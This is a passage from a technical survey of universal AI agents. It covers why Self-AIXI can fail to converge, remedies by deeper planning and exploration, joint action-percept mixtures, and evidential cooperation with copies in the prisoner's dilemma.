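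At every step the agent chooses "up" or "down". Up gives a reward of $R$ until the agent first chooses down, and nothing after that. Down gives a reward of 1 if the previous $k$ actions were also down, and otherwise nothing. Here $k$ is the number of actions the agent optimizes before it relies on its self-model, so $k=1$ for Self-AIXI. The reward $R$ lies between $\gamma^{k+1}$ and $\gamma^k$.

Take Self-AIXI with γ = 0.9 and $R=0.85$. Always choosing up is worth 0.85. Always choosing down gives no reward on the first step and 1 on every later step, so it is worth 0.9 and is optimal. But suppose ζ predicts that the agent will go back to up after its first down. Down then gives no reward on the first two steps. Even if every later step gave 1, it would be worth at most 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent chooses up.

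The forecast is wrong, as it was for the swimmer. After one down, the agent would choose down again, because the second down brings an immediate reward, but it never chooses the first. If ζ also predicts up at every later step, its shortfall is 0.05 after an up and 1 after a down. The ratio is 20, far above the permitted 1.11.

The last step is to find a Solomonoff mixture that makes this forecast. The simplicity prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, so Meulemans and colleagues build one for this purpose. They extend Leike and Hutter's idea of a dogmatic prior from beliefs about the world to an agent's beliefs about itself. The construction has two parts.

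First, the machine assigns its shortest codes, of 1, 2, 3 bits and so on, to several trivial variants of one program. Each variant always chooses up when used as a policy and is the true environment when used as an environment. Nine such variants hold more than 99.8 percent of the prior weight in both mixtures.

This makes ζ predict up as long as the agent has only chosen up. It does not determine what ζ predicts after a down, which eliminates all nine programs as policies. The second part of the construction covers that case by adding a "reverting" copy of every other program. The copy behaves like the original until there have been $k$ downs in a row, then always chooses up. Its code is at least 8 bits shorter than the original's (unless the original is itself a reverting copy), so it has at least 256 times the weight. If the observed actions are $k$ downs in a row followed by ups, the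 copy gives them at least as high a probability as the original does. After the $k$ downs, ζ therefore assigns a probability above 99 percent to up.

The environment mixture ξ starts with more than 99 percent of its weight on the true environment, and no percept can lower that weight because the true environment is deterministic. AIXI with the same ξ chooses down from the beginning and soon receives a reward of 1 on every step. Self-AIXI therefore fails purely because of its beliefs about itself, whereas Leike and Hutter's priors made AIXI fail by giving it false beliefs about the world.

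The theorem holds for every fixed $k$ and every oracle, including a dummy oracle that always gives the same answer, in which case only ordinary programs remain. For each such agent, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent does not converge to the optimal policy under its own mixture. With a reflective oracle, the policy class contains the agent, so of the assumptions behind Theorem 16, only the off-policy condition can have failed. A second version of the proof covers agents with a single joint mixture. Meulemans and colleagues note that Wyeth concurrently indicated, without a rigorous proof, that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI.

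This result shows that a universal machine exists for which Self-AIXI fails. It does not show that Self-AIXI fails for every universal machine, or for any machine that someone would choose without wanting it to fail, although Meulemans and colleagues state more broadly elsewhere that Solomonoff mixtures do not satisfy the condition. A defender of the conjecture could point out that the machine is exotic even if the class is not, but would then need a definition of an ordinary machine, which nobody has, and a proof that the condition holds for one. Meulemans and colleagues describe proving the condition for any particular classes and mixtures as an open problem.

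For Self-AIXI, this is worse than the usual dependence on the prior. A passive predictor with a badly chosen machine makes a limited number of extra errors, whereas this agent loses some reward at every step, forever, even in a world it understands.

### Looking more steps ahead

On the island, the obvious remedy is to let the agent plan two actions instead of one. It would then choose the jump and the swimming together and have no need to predict whether it will swim. Meulemans and colleagues define a family of agents that do this to any depth. Let $V_\rho$ be the value of letting the mixture ρ choose all later actions. For Self-AIXI, ρ combines ξ with ζ, and $V_\rho$ is the familiar $V^\zeta_\xi$. The $k$-step action value is

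$$Q^1_\rho(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma V_\rho(hae)\big]$$

$$Q^k_\rho(h,a)=\sum_e\rho(e\mid ha)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{k-1}_\rho(hae,a')\big]$$

A $k$-step planner takes the action with the highest $Q^k_\rho$. Self-AIXI is the planner with $k=1$, and AIXI is the limit as $k$ grows.

Meulemans and colleagues first extend the 2023 result to these planners. Their Theorem 4.31 covers groups of interacting agents, each with its own mixture. It gives conditions under which it becomes almost certain, in the long run, that each agent's mixture predicts the agent's future experience to within any chosen error, and that each agent's policy comes within any chosen margin of the best one by the agent's own estimate. For a single agent, this is close to Theorem 16. Theorem 4.31 still requires the off-policy condition and holds $k$ fixed.

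A larger fixed $k$ does solve particular tasks. In the up-and-down task with $R=0.85$, suppose the self-model always predicts up. The planner values $K$ downs in a row at $0.9-0.9^K$, because it expects to collect rewards only until its self-model takes over. This value exceeds 0.85 once $K$ reaches 29. But the planner with $k=29$ fails in another environment with another machine, where 29 downs in a row give no reward and up gives about 0.045. It loses less than 0.005 in discounted value, but the difference in later rewards is large, since an agent that persisted would receive 1 per step instead of 0.045.

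Proposition 4.33 removes the problem by letting the horizon grow. At step $t$ the agent plans $k_t$ steps ahead and accepts any action whose value is within $\epsilon_t$ of the best. If $k_t$ goes to infinity and $\epsilon_t$ goes to zero, the conclusion of Theorem 4.31 follows without the off-policy condition.

It is easy to see why for a single agent. For $k$ steps, the planner performs the same maximizations as the optimal policy. The two differ only in the value they assign to the histories at the end, which lies between 0 and 1 and which discounting multiplies by $\gamma^k$. So

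$$0\;\le\;V^*_\rho(h)-\max_aQ^k_\rho(h,a)\;\le\;\gamma^k$$

The agent also does at least as well as this estimate. At the next step it plans again, one step beyond where the first plan ended, and replacing a predicted action with a maximizing one cannot lower the estimated value. If the horizon never shrinks and ϵ is the largest tolerance from step $t$ on, the policy π of such an agent therefore satisfies

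$$V^*_\rho(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_\rho(h_{<t})\;\le\;\gamma^{k_t}+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Both terms go to zero. Unlike the 2023 theorems, this bound gives a rate of convergence. With exact maximization and γ = 0.9, planning 29 steps ahead guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05, and planning 44 steps ahead guarantees at most 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the same guarantees require 299 and 459 steps.

The proposition still assumes that the mixture covers the truth about the agent and its environment. The reflective universal inductor meets that requirement for planners of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two results in their Theorem 5.32, which leaves no unproved assumption about untried actions. The theorem holds in every environment that a program can generate with a limited number of queries to the inductor's oracle, including all computable environments.

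However, the standard is still the policy that the agent itself estimates to be best. If ρ is wrong about how the environment responds to actions the agent never takes, planning will not correct the error. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy, in any environment, is a best response to some set of beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts.

### What the repair costs

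Self-AIXI was designed to avoid searching through later actions, and this repair brings the search back. With 4 actions and 16 percepts, a full tree 29 steps deep has about $10^{52}$ leaves. Sampling from ζ no longer avoids this search, because the maxima are nested again.

Proposition 4.33 allows the horizon to grow as slowly as $\log_2 t$, rounded down, in which case the tree at step $t$ has at most $t^6$ leaves. But a shorter horizon weakens the guarantee. After a million steps, such an agent plans 19 steps ahead and may still fall short by 0.135 at γ = 0.9.

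A more basic objection is that the bound does not depend on the self-model. It would still hold if the agent replaced $V_\rho$ with zero, ignoring everything beyond its horizon. The agent approaches AIXI's performance because it gradually becomes AIXI, so the bound gives little evidence about whether self-prediction can replace planning.

A good self-model does reduce the planning depth that an agent needs. The term $\gamma^k$ is the worst case for the histories at the end of the search. If the self-model's shortfall there is at most 0.1, the agent's own shortfall is at most $0.1\,\gamma^k$, and 7 steps of planning at γ = 0.9 achieve what otherwise takes 29. The tree shrinks from $10^{52}$ leaves to about $4\times10^{12}$. This is roughly what a learned policy contributes to a program such as MuZero. But the search covers many histories unlike any the agent has experienced, so the agent cannot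 know that its self-model is good there.

Wyeth also points out that an agent that plans its later actions assumes it will control them, and sometimes it will not. In an example he takes from Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn to avoid the rooms.

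In the island example, suppose instead that the agent gets cramp in half of all attempts and sinks whatever it decides. Then $p=0.5$ is accurate, a jump really is worth 0.45, and staying is correct. A two-step planner would jump anyway, because it assumes it can choose to swim. Self-AIXI avoids this mistake because it doubts its later actions, though the same doubt holds it back in the version where it could swim. Each extra step of planning removes this protection for one more future step. Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is inherent.

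### Exploration as another remedy

An agent could instead keep its one-step rule and sometimes act at random. Kim and Lee proved that this makes the off-policy condition unnecessary, and the island example shows how. Suppose the agent takes a random action on one step in a hundred and otherwise still prefers to stay. It then jumps by accident with probability 0.005 per step and, once in the water, swims with probability 0.995. Its self-model has two candidates, an accurate description of this behaviour and the random policy.

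A jump now makes the accurate candidate 100 times less likely relative to the random policy instead of eliminating it, but twenty earlier stays have made it nearly a million times more likely. So $p$ is close to 0.995, and a jump is worth about 0.90, while staying is worth about 0.52. The agent could not go on preferring to stay, which contradicts the supposition. A positive probability of jumping under the agent's own policy is enough for this to happen, even if the agent has never jumped, because it lets ζ connect a jump with the rest of what it has learned.

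Sometimes the agent has to jump to tell candidates apart. If a third candidate jumped just as rarely but then sank, the agent could not distinguish it from the accurate one by staying. The agent might then have to wait for an accidental jump, which takes 200 steps on average.

Wyeth relies on the same effect when he analyses cases where something outside the agent may alter its actions. He assumes that every action always has some minimum chance of occurring, and admits in a footnote that this builds in exploration. Under that assumption, the agent's estimates become accurate for all actions, including those it would not have chosen.

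Thompson sampling, the usual remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration, is less suitable here. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with a reflective oracle can carry it out, given a suitable prior. But the program has to follow the optimal policy for each environment it draws, and finding that policy takes planning. In a known environment such as the island, there is nothing to draw, so the Thompson sampler simply plans and therefore jumps.

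With random exploration, the agent still needs little computation to make a decision, since it evaluates each action by sampling from ζ, but it loses reward. If it acts randomly on one step in a hundred, one jump in 200 ends in drowning, and on an island where the water really is deadly, the agent will eventually fall in.

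## One model for actions and percepts (2025 to 2026)

Random exploration helps the self-model ζ connect an untried action with what the agent already knows about itself. But the action still doesn't count as evidence about the world, because Self-AIXI updates its environment weights only on percepts. In 2025, several researchers removed this restriction by merging ζ and the environment mixture ξ into a joint mixture ρ. The effect of this change depends almost entirely on the prior.

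### One set of weights instead of two

Each hypothesis λ in the joint mixture generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a universe because it includes the agent. Its policy is $\lambda(a\mid h)$, its environment is $\lambda(e\mid ha)$, and both share a single weight $w(\lambda)$.

| Event | Separate mixtures ξ and ζ | Joint mixture ρ |
|---|---|---|
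| The agent takes action $a$ | $\omega(\pi\mid ha)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\dfrac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$; environment weights stay the same | $w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\dfrac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$ |
| Percept $e$ arrives | $w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\dfrac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\xi(e\mid ha)}$; policy weights stay the same | $w(\lambda\mid hae)=w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\dfrac{\lambda(e\mid ha)}{\rho(e\mid ha)}$ |

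Suppose the robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site considers two equally likely universes. In one, the room is irradiated, the robot drops its tool with probability 0.4, and its camera then fails with probability 0.5. In the other, the room is safe and these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. At the start, ρ assigns probability 0.3 to a camera failure. If the robot drops its tool, the weight of the irradiated universe rises to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.225 = 0.89, and the probability of a camera failure rises to 0.46. A Self-AIXI agent with the same policies and environments in two separate classes would conclude that it is clumsy and keep the probability of a camera failure at 0.3.

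### Three agents with a joint mixture

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, took the most direct route. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's universal mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It treats $\rho(e\mid ha)$ as its environment and plans optimally in it, as AIXI does with ξ. (It conditions on the actions it has already taken, but not on those it intends to take later.)

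Because of this planning, no program can approximate joint AIXI's choices from below. Joint AIXI is therefore outside its own hypothesis class, and the merging theorem does not apply. It is hard to say anything useful about the actions such an agent will take, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In their simple test environment, the actions are 0 and 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's ξ includes this environment, so it always gives the correct rewards at least a fixed positive probability. Under the joint mixture, however, the probability of the correct rewards goes to zero along some sequence of actions. The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane.

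A class of two universes shows how action predictions can favor a worse model of the environment. The first universe predicts the rewards perfectly but gives each action only probability 0.5. The second gives the agent's actual actions probability 0.9 and the correct rewards probability 0.9. The first therefore assigns each step probability 0.5 and the second 0.81, so the second ends up with nearly all the weight even though it predicts rewards worse. A third universe with the second's action probabilities and the first's reward probabilities would predict better than both. But even the universal class may lack this combination, because a program that approximates a universe's joint probabilities from below cannot always do the same for its action and reward probabilities separately.

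The harmful action sequences are incomputable, and joint AIXI may never produce one. It is not known whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. As a partial remedy, Wyeth and Hutter rescale the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments.

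Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI avoids the problem in another way. Its ρ covers the universes that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_\rho(h,a)$ and uses ρ to predict everything afterwards. Its own policy is then in the class, so merging applies. Wyeth asks what happens if this agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. Since ρ never gives a finite history probability zero, the agent can always work out what would follow from the other actions. He leaves open how sensible these answers remain as the probabilities of the other actions shrink.

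The one-step embedded Bayesian agent of Meulemans and colleagues follows the same rule with any joint mixture, universal or not. They describe it as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. When every universe is deterministic, considering an action rules out the universes in which the agent acts differently, and the agent picks the action whose remaining universes have the highest average value.

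| Agent | Universes in ρ | Later actions | Is its own policy covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Those whose probabilities a program can approach from below | Optimized | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Those a program with a reflective oracle can compute | Predicted by ρ | Yes |
| One-step embedded Bayesian agent | Any countable class | Predicted by ρ | Only if the class is suitable |

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

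An agent's action serves as evidence most clearly in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the opponent does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. An agent that predicts its opponent's move independently of its own therefore defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

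Now let the agent be unsure whether it faces a copy. It gives probability α to an opponent with the same policy, and otherwise treats the opponent as an independent draw from the same class of policies, half of which cooperate. If the agent cooperates, the opponent does too with probability (1+α)/2. If it defects, the opponent cooperates with probability (1−α)/2. So

$$Q(\text{cooperate})=2\cdot\frac{1+\alpha}{2}=1+\alpha$$

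$$Q(\text{defect})=3\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+1\cdot\frac{1+\alpha}{2}=2-\alpha$$

The agent cooperates if α is above ½. At α = 0.8, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. This is evidential reasoning, since the agent's move does not cause the opponent's. A causal version of the agent would keep its weights fixed while it compared the two moves. It would expect the opponent to cooperate half the time whichever move it made, so it would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, and defect.

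Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a repeated game in which two such agents start with the same prior, care only about the current round, and have to find out whether they are alike. The agents really are identical and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from the class defects in the first $k$ rounds when its opponent does. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has weight proportional to $\alpha m_k$, because it has to account for only one policy. The independent hypothesis has to account for two, so its weight is proportional to $(1-\alpha)m_k^2$. The agents begin to cooperate once the first is larger, which happens when

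$$\alpha>\frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

For example, if the policy that always defects has weight 0.05 and each round of defection rules out half of the remaining policies, agents with α = 0.1 defect for four rounds and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.04, they defect forever, because $m_k$ never falls below 0.05, which keeps the threshold at about 0.048 or higher.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a large α, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones of similar complexity. This overstates the case, because α is the total weight of all copies. A given pair of identical 100-bit policies gets far more weight when described as copies than when described separately, but the remaining weight is spread over vastly more pairs of different policies. "Always defect" is also a very short program, which keeps the threshold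 high.

### Why the joint mixture often changes nothing

The joint agent behaves differently only if its prior links policies to environments. When $w(\lambda)=\omega(\pi)\,w(\nu)$ for every universe, the weight after a history of $t$ steps is proportional to

$$\Big[\omega(\pi)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\Big]\Big[w(\nu)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)\Big]$$

The actions affect only the first bracket and the percepts only the second, apart from joining the history on which both halves depend. The policy half of ρ is therefore exactly ζ and the environment half is ξ. Meulemans and colleagues prove this as Proposition 3.17 for universes where every action and percept always has nonzero probability. Under such a prior, the one-step embedded agent is Self-AIXI.

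A link between policy and environment in the prior may also have no effect on predictions. Suppose there are three equally likely universes, whose policies pull the left of two levers with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Either lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the middle universe and 0.4 in the other two. A first pull of either lever leaves the probability of the middle universe at one third, so the expected reward stays at 0.53. Meulemans and colleagues note that for some strongly linked priors, ρ makes the same predictions as the separate mixtures at every step. Even then, the prior can matter to an agent that explores by Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them.

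Wyeth's Observation 1 is more surprising, because it covers priors that do link the two. With a reflective oracle, a program can compute each half of a universe separately and recombine the halves freely. The separate mixtures ξ and ζ together form one of the universes in ρ. Conversely, the environment half of ρ is one of the candidates in ξ, and its policy half is one of the candidates in ζ. Each side therefore dominates the other. For every history $h$,

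$$c\,\xi^\zeta(h)\;\le\;\rho(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\rho)\,\omega(\rho)}\,\xi^\zeta(h)$$

where $c$ is the weight of the separate model in ρ, and $w(\rho)$ and $\omega(\rho)$ are the weights of ρ's two halves in ξ and ζ. Wyeth concludes that the choice between one mixture and two is only an inductive bias. For this reason he uses the joint mixture mainly for simplicity. The argument fails without the oracle, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that the environment half of the ordinary universal mixture does not dominate AIXI's ξ.

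This only appears to conflict with a theorem of Meulemans and colleagues, which is about the weights of individual universes, whereas Observation 1 is about the predictions of whole mixtures. They show that Solomonoff priors always link policies to environments, and that the strength of the link has no upper limit. If a policy and an environment share a 1,000-bit subroutine, a program for both needs to contain it only once, so the pair's weight in the joint prior is roughly $2^{1000}$ times the product of the separate weights. Self-AIXI does not need to find the pair separately, because it can adopt the two halves of ρ. If describing each half takes 200 bits, Self-AIXI's total log loss is at most 400 bits higher than that of ρ, however much the agent has in common with its environment.

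However, two mixtures that agree up to a constant factor can still lead to different actions. In the repeated game, the mixtures with α = 0.1 and α = 0.04 differ by a factor of at most 2.5 on every history, and both learn to predict the actual play. Yet one pair of agents ends up cooperating and the other never does, because each agent's choice depends on what it expects would follow the move it does not make.

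Joint and separate agents behave differently in the prisoner's dilemma because of a restriction on the separate ones. In the usual theory of repeated games, a separate agent models its opponent's current move as independent of its own, since the players move at the same time. It always defects when only immediate rewards matter. Meulemans and colleagues remove this restriction by giving the separate agent an extra candidate environment, with weight α, in which the opponent copies the agent's current move. The agent then cooperates above exactly the same threshold as the joint agent. It wrongly believes that its move causes the opponent's, but nothing in the game ever contradicts this belief. More generally, both kinds of agent can reach the same equilibria once environments can respond to the current action.

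Meulemans and colleagues reply that a large weight is easier to justify for a copy of oneself than for an ad hoc environment that copies one's moves. That is doubtful under a simplicity prior. Wyeth and Hutter call an environment that returns the agent's own action the simplest possible one, and adding the payoffs takes only a few more bits. The joint model still has an advantage when the game changes. An agent that believes it faces a copy of itself can use its self-model to predict the opponent even when their moves need not match, for example if the two play different roles.

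### When the agent does not control its actions

Self-AIXI can allow for its own malfunctions without a joint mixture, because it predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

Suppose cleaning a radioactive room brings the robot a reward of 1, dropping the tool there brings 0, and staying outside brings 0.5. Inside, radiation makes the robot drop its tool on 70 percent of visits, whatever it decided to do. The history records what the robot did. After 100 visits, AIXI's model of the environment is perfect, since cleaning has always brought 1 and dropping the tool has always brought 0. AIXI plans to clean, values a visit at 1, and goes in again. Neither more data nor deeper planning would help, because AIXI never estimates how likely it is to carry out its plan. An agent that predicts its own actions from the record expects to clean about 30 percent of the time, so it values a visit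 at 0.3 and stays outside.

Wyeth describes such malfunctions with a function $f$, which takes the agent's choice and the history so far and returns the action that the agent performs. If a program with the reflective oracle can compute both $f$ and the environment, and if $f$ leaves every action some minimum probability, then along the agent's history

$$Q_\rho(h,a)-Q^{f\circ\pi_S}_\mu(h,a)\to0$$

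where $f\circ\pi_S$ is the agent's policy after corruption and π_S here stands for the policy of self-reflective AIXI. The agent's estimates therefore come to allow for interference with its later actions.

Interference with the current action is a separate matter, because the agent compares actions as if it were sure to perform the one it picks. This does no harm if the noise is mild. Let each of the other actions replace the chosen one with probability δ. Choosing $a$ is then worth

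$$(1-|\mathcal{A}|\,\delta)\,Q(a)+\delta\sum_{a'}Q(a')$$

The sum is the same for every choice, so the agent should still choose the action with the highest $Q$ as long as δ is below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, which Wyeth assumes. If $f$ does not depend on the choice, no choice is better than another. But if a wiring fault always swaps left and right, the coefficient of $Q(a)$ is −1, and the agent keeps turning the wrong way. Wyeth considers this fairly reasonable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to perform when it is in control, but it is a serious defect for a robot with crossed wires.

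An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, hardened AIXI, can deal with the crossed wires. At every step it recalculates what it must have chosen in the past, and can then treat the corruption as part of the environment. So whether AIXI can learn about its own malfunctions depends on whether its history records the actions it chose or the ones it performed. If it records the choices, AIXI can learn that deciding to clean a hot room usually ends with a dropped tool. One weakness of this design is that it assumes the recalculation itself is free of corruption.

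A joint mixture gives an agent more than self-prediction when the agent's own malfunction is also evidence about its environment. The robot that dropped its tool became more confident that the room was irradiated, and so expected its camera to fail. An agent that models actions and percepts separately could reach the same conclusion only if dropped tools were already a sign of camera trouble in one of its candidate environments.

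### Policy distillation or a part of the world

Researchers disagree about what Self-AIXI models. Wyeth and Hutter listed it among the embedded versions of AIXI because it is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Three months later, Wyeth read it as a theory of policy distillation. Meulemans and colleagues do not count it as embedded, but they build their own embedded agents on its decision rule.

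The distillation reading fits the definition better, since the agent would need ζ to build on its earlier maximizations even if it were entirely outside its world. Under Observation 1, the other reading remains possible for very rich classes. According to Wyeth, Self-AIXI can approximately learn in those classes that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not embedded.

In practice one system can be both. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a single sequence model $\hat\rho$ to predict actions, observations and rewards together. Their agent estimates the value of each action by sampling continuations from the model, then chooses with probability

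$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\hat\rho(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,\hat Q_{\hat\rho}(h,a)\big)$$

As β grows, this approaches the one-step maximum of the embedded Bayesian agent. With a moderate β, the agent stays closer to its self-model. If the model assigns cooperation a probability of 0.2 and cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting, β = 2 raises the probability to 0.65. After each batch of games, Weis and colleagues retrain the model on all the data so far, which distills the improved choices into it.

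Retraining changes the policy, which changes the data for the next round. The grain-of-truth problem has the same circularity, but with a class of programs instead of a neural network. Weis and colleagues prove that, under continuity assumptions, there is at least one parameter setting where gradient training on the resulting data would leave the model unchanged. They cannot guarantee that there is a setting where no other parameters would predict the resulting data better.

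A joint model that learns only from the agent's own behaviour can also miss facts about the environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines a minimal joint model that treats two histories as the same if they lead to the same predictions of future actions and observations. An environment model predicts observations for any actions it is given. If an agent never leaves its island, the minimal joint model need not distinguish safe water from deadly water, but an environment model must. Weis and colleagues reduce this problem by first training their model on games between randomly drawn players, which include many moves that a trained agent would rarely make.

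Weis and colleagues tested the agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy, without being told which. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the agents were told whom they were facing, or were trained only against one another, they ended up defecting.

This cooperation differs from the cooperation between copies that the theory describes. If the agents had been reasoning that similar agents act alike, telling them that the opponent was another learner should have made cooperation easier. Weis and colleagues attribute the result to mutual pressure. Agents that have to work out whom they are facing learn to adapt during a game, which lets an opponent push them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents push each other in this way, both gradually start to cooperate.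 A standard learning method with no predictive model of itself also learned to cooperate in the mixed games, so the effect did not require self-prediction.
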